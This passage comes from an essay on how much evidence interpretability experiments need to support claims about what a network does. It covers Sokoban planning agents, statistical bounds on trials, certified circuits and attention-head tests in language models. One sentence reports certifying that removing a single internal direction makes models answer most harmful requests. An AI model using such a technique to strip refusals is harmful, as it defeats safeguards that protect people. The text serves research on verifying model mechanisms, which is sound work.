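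As a definition, the proposal has the odd consequence, which Morrison accepts, that the algorithm a network implements depends partly on its learning rule. Two identical networks could go through the same internal states on every input and still implement different algorithms, because later training would change their weights differently. Whether an agent compares two routes before a move surely can't depend on how someone might train it afterwards. The investigator also still has to propose the candidate algorithms and decide what counts as one change.

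Learning speed is more useful as evidence. Geiger and colleagues also think a good explanation should help predict what a network will learn next. One could change a rule of Sokoban, for example by letting the player pull boxes as well as push them, and measure how quickly different agents adapt. An agent that builds routes from a few weights encoding how boxes move might need to change mainly those weights, while one that relies on separate rules of thumb for many kinds of position might need to change far more. An agent could also learn quickly because its old rules of thumb happened to suit the new game, so the experimenter would still have to check which weights had changed and whether the agent now formed routes that included pulling.

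## Does looking inside remove the problem of too many inputs?

Looking inside a network only partly removes the problem. Researchers do it partly because nobody can run a network on every possible input, but they have to run probes and interventions on particular inputs too. An 8-by-8 Sokoban board has about 10^46 possible layouts, so someone who watches plans form on a thousand of them has left nearly all of them untested. How much this matters depends on whether "this network plans" means that it planned on the inputs the researchers tried, that it usually plans, or that it always does.

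### Tried inputs, most inputs and all inputs

Experiments are enough to support a claim about the inputs they tested. In five published examples, the Sokoban agent found a way around a new wall, which is enough to show that it can revise a plan, but not how often it does.

Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the claim that a network usually plans is incomplete unless it specifies which inputs and interventions "usually" covers. For example, attempts to change the Sokoban agent's intended path usually worked on handmade levels but seldom on hard ones. The result can also depend on the intervention, since a network may pass a test that swaps each part of an explanation with a probability of 0.1 but fail a harsher one that uses 0.5.

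Once the researcher has fixed both choices, a random sample can support the claim. To estimate a success rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, it is enough to run

n = log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. For an error of at most 2 percentage points and a δ of 5%, this is about 4,600 trials, whether there are a million possible inputs or 10^46. So for this kind of claim, the sheer number of inputs is not a problem.

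The formula assumes that the researcher chose n in advance. In practice, researchers check their results as they come in, and may stop when the results look good or search for failures. Asiaee therefore uses wider error bounds that hold throughout the experiment, and reweights the results if the researcher focused on likely failures. With these bounds, some apparent differences between methods of explaining a network were too small for the data to support.

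Random trials are poor at finding rare behaviour. If a network does something different on one input in 10,000, 4,600 random trials have about a 63% chance of missing it. Missing it hardly affects the claim that the network usually plans, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether an agent ever hides its aims.

Showing that a network always works in a certain way requires a proof or a complete test. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give such proofs for circuits in image networks. They pair the network with a copy in which everything outside the proposed circuit stays fixed. A verification tool then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen amount whenever both receive the same input from a given region. Circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network after extremely small changes to the image. The proven circuits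 cannot fail in this way within their region, but that region contains only slight variations of a few chosen images.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that a circuit search will give the same result after a limited number of changes to the examples it used. The result then depends less on which examples were chosen, but a stable circuit can still poorly describe what the network does with other kinds of input.

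### What it costs to establish a claim

He and colleagues ask how many trials it takes to test a claim about a network's mechanism, meaning the rule that takes the network from one state to the next. Some experiment must be able to distinguish the actual network from every network for which the claim is false. If none can, more data will not help. For example, someone who sees only inputs and outputs at a delay of two steps cannot tell the parity network from the chain.

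If an experiment can separate them, the cost depends on how quickly it does so. Each result is more probable under one network than the other, and the logarithm of the ratio measures how much evidence it gives. Now take the network that would make the claim false and is hardest to distinguish from the real one. He and colleagues write D* for the average evidence per trial against this rival, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way. An experimenter who wants to assert a false claim with a probability of at most α, and to be sure of eventually asserting a true one, needs on average at least

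log(1/α) / D*

trials. They also prove that, as α becomes very small, an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand can get arbitrarily close to this minimum, in proportion.

One of their tests concerned a language model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which had to name the capital of a country. The claim was that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts. In each trial, the experimenters carried out an interchange intervention on a set of heads, using a prompt about another country, and counted a success if the model then preferred that country's capital. The best set succeeded on 97.3% of fresh prompts. The nearest rival is a network in which it succeeds on exactly 90%, so

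D* = 0.973 × log(0.973/0.9) + 0.027 × log(0.027/0.1) ≈ 0.0405

With α at 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.0, and the minimum is 74 trials on average. The actual test took 100.

Halving a small gap between the success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. In another small model, the chosen heads succeeded on 90.7% of prompts in the same task, so the test needed at least roughly 11,000 trials. It took 14,093.

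### Testing the cost law on language models

These two tests were among 223 that He and colleagues ran on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. A search first proposed sets of heads, and a pilot study estimated how well each set worked. Before the first real trial, the researchers recorded each claim and predicted how many interventions it would need. They certified 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and every certified set also passed its threshold on fresh prompts. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. The three claims they could not certify all had a threshold of 98%, and the heads succeeded on 98.04 to 98.10% of trials, which was too close to the threshold to settle even with 200,000 trials per claim.

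Researchers more often run a circuit on a batch of prompts and compare its score with the threshold. He and colleagues tested this simpler method on six versions of GPT-2, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted the false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. This happens because a set of heads that works on 89.5% of all prompts will work on more than 90 out of 100 random ones over a third of the time. The stricter method accepted none of the false claims in 3,600 simulated tests.

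Showing that a small circuit is enough takes far fewer trials than showing that no smaller one is. To show that a circuit is enough, the experimenter needs one set of heads that works, and may use any method to find it as long as the evidence comes from trials run after choosing it. Ruling out smaller circuits means showing that every smaller set fails. Qwen2.5 0.5B has 336 heads, which form 56,280 pairs. In the task about capitals, it took 100 trials to establish that three heads were enough and 114,148 to rule out all the pairs. Most pairs never worked and needed only two trials each, so the total was large because there were so many pairs.

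Identifying one mechanism and testing it well can be enough to show that a network plans on a given set of inputs. Showing that it does not plan is harder, because it requires ruling out every mechanism that would count as planning, and nobody has a complete list of those.

### When one unit goes unrecorded

D* can be zero even for an experimenter who looks inside the network, if part of it remains unobserved. He and colleagues give an example with four noisy parity units. The experimenter sets all four, lets the network run for one step and records three of them. The recorded values depend on the starting values and on those three units' own errors. The fourth unit's error rate affects only its own next value, which the experimenter doesn't record.

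They then tried to determine φ, the measure from integrated information theory. The same recordings are consistent with any φ from 0 to 1.13 bits, depending on how reliable the hidden unit is. However many trials the experimenter runs, any valid 95% interval for φ must be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, which is most of the possible range, since φ cannot exceed 1.21 bits in a four-unit network. In a claim about planning, the hidden unit might be the one that compares two routes.

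Recording the fourth unit or waiting another step would solve the problem, because after another step the other units would have received its value as input. With two hidden units, waiting is not always enough. In a five-unit network of the same kind, two hidden units that are right 70% and 90% of the time produce exactly the same recordings as two that are right 75% and 82% of the time, no matter how long the experimenter watches. Setting one of the hidden units by hand once would distinguish the two cases.

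### From one step to a whole workflow

The certified claims about language models are simple, such as that certain heads carry an answer. Using 120 to 200 trials per model, He and colleagues also certified for five models that removing a single direction from the model's internal states makes it answer more than 90% of harmful requests.

The claim that a network plans is much stronger, because it covers several steps and their effects on one another. Nobody has yet reported a certificate for a whole workflow of this kind.

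Testing each step separately need not add much statistical burden. If a workflow had three steps, testing each at an error level α of 1.67% would keep the total risk at 5%, and log(1/α) would rise only from 3.0 to 4.1. Defining a trial that clearly succeeds or fails for each step is harder. With the Sokoban agent, one might add a wall across a planned route and count a success only if the blocked part of the path fades, a new route forms, and the agent follows it. The result would still apply only to the kind of level the experimenter had sampled.

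### Reading the weights

A researcher who understands a network's weights can sometimes predict how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. For example, we can use the toy network's update rule to work out what the network will do after a million inputs, without running it. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast their analysis of the Sokoban agent's weights with language-model explanations that trace causes and effects on one prompt, and so hold only for that prompt.

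The agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the walls around the edge. The same weights extend paths at every square, so they should work on larger boards too, but training had made them strong enough only for short distances. The agent solved a level on a 20-by-20 board but failed on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions of it, and on the largest board its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain its internal state by 1.2, which had helped on the zigzag levels, also let it solve the 40-by-40 version. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.

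Such a small change may matter because its effect compounds with each added square. If a path keeps 80% of its strength with each square, about 0.01% is left after 40 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves about 20% after 40 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so paths grow stronger with distance and wrong ones may no longer fade. The real network is more complicated because its units limit how large their values can become, but it failed in much the same way.

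The researchers' account explained why the agent failed on a board 16 times larger than any in its training, and the repair they based on it worked. This is good evidence that they had found a general procedure, because rules of thumb for particular positions on small boards would probably not have improved this way.

It does not show that the agent plans on every board. The trained agent failed this level, and the altered one still fails on much larger ones. The part of the network that chooses the move also accepts only 10-by-10 boards, so on larger boards the researchers replaced it with a small probe that predicts the original network's moves with 77.9% accuracy. Their account of the weights is also incomplete. Strengthening only the weights of the path channels, where the agent stores its plans, worked less well than strengthening the larger group.

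They still worked out what the channels represent partly by watching them on sample levels, and 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained. Language models are even harder to explain, and researchers have not explained a large one in this much detail. As He and colleagues point out, even when a model's weights are public, there are too many prompts to try them all, so claims about its mechanism still depend on samples.
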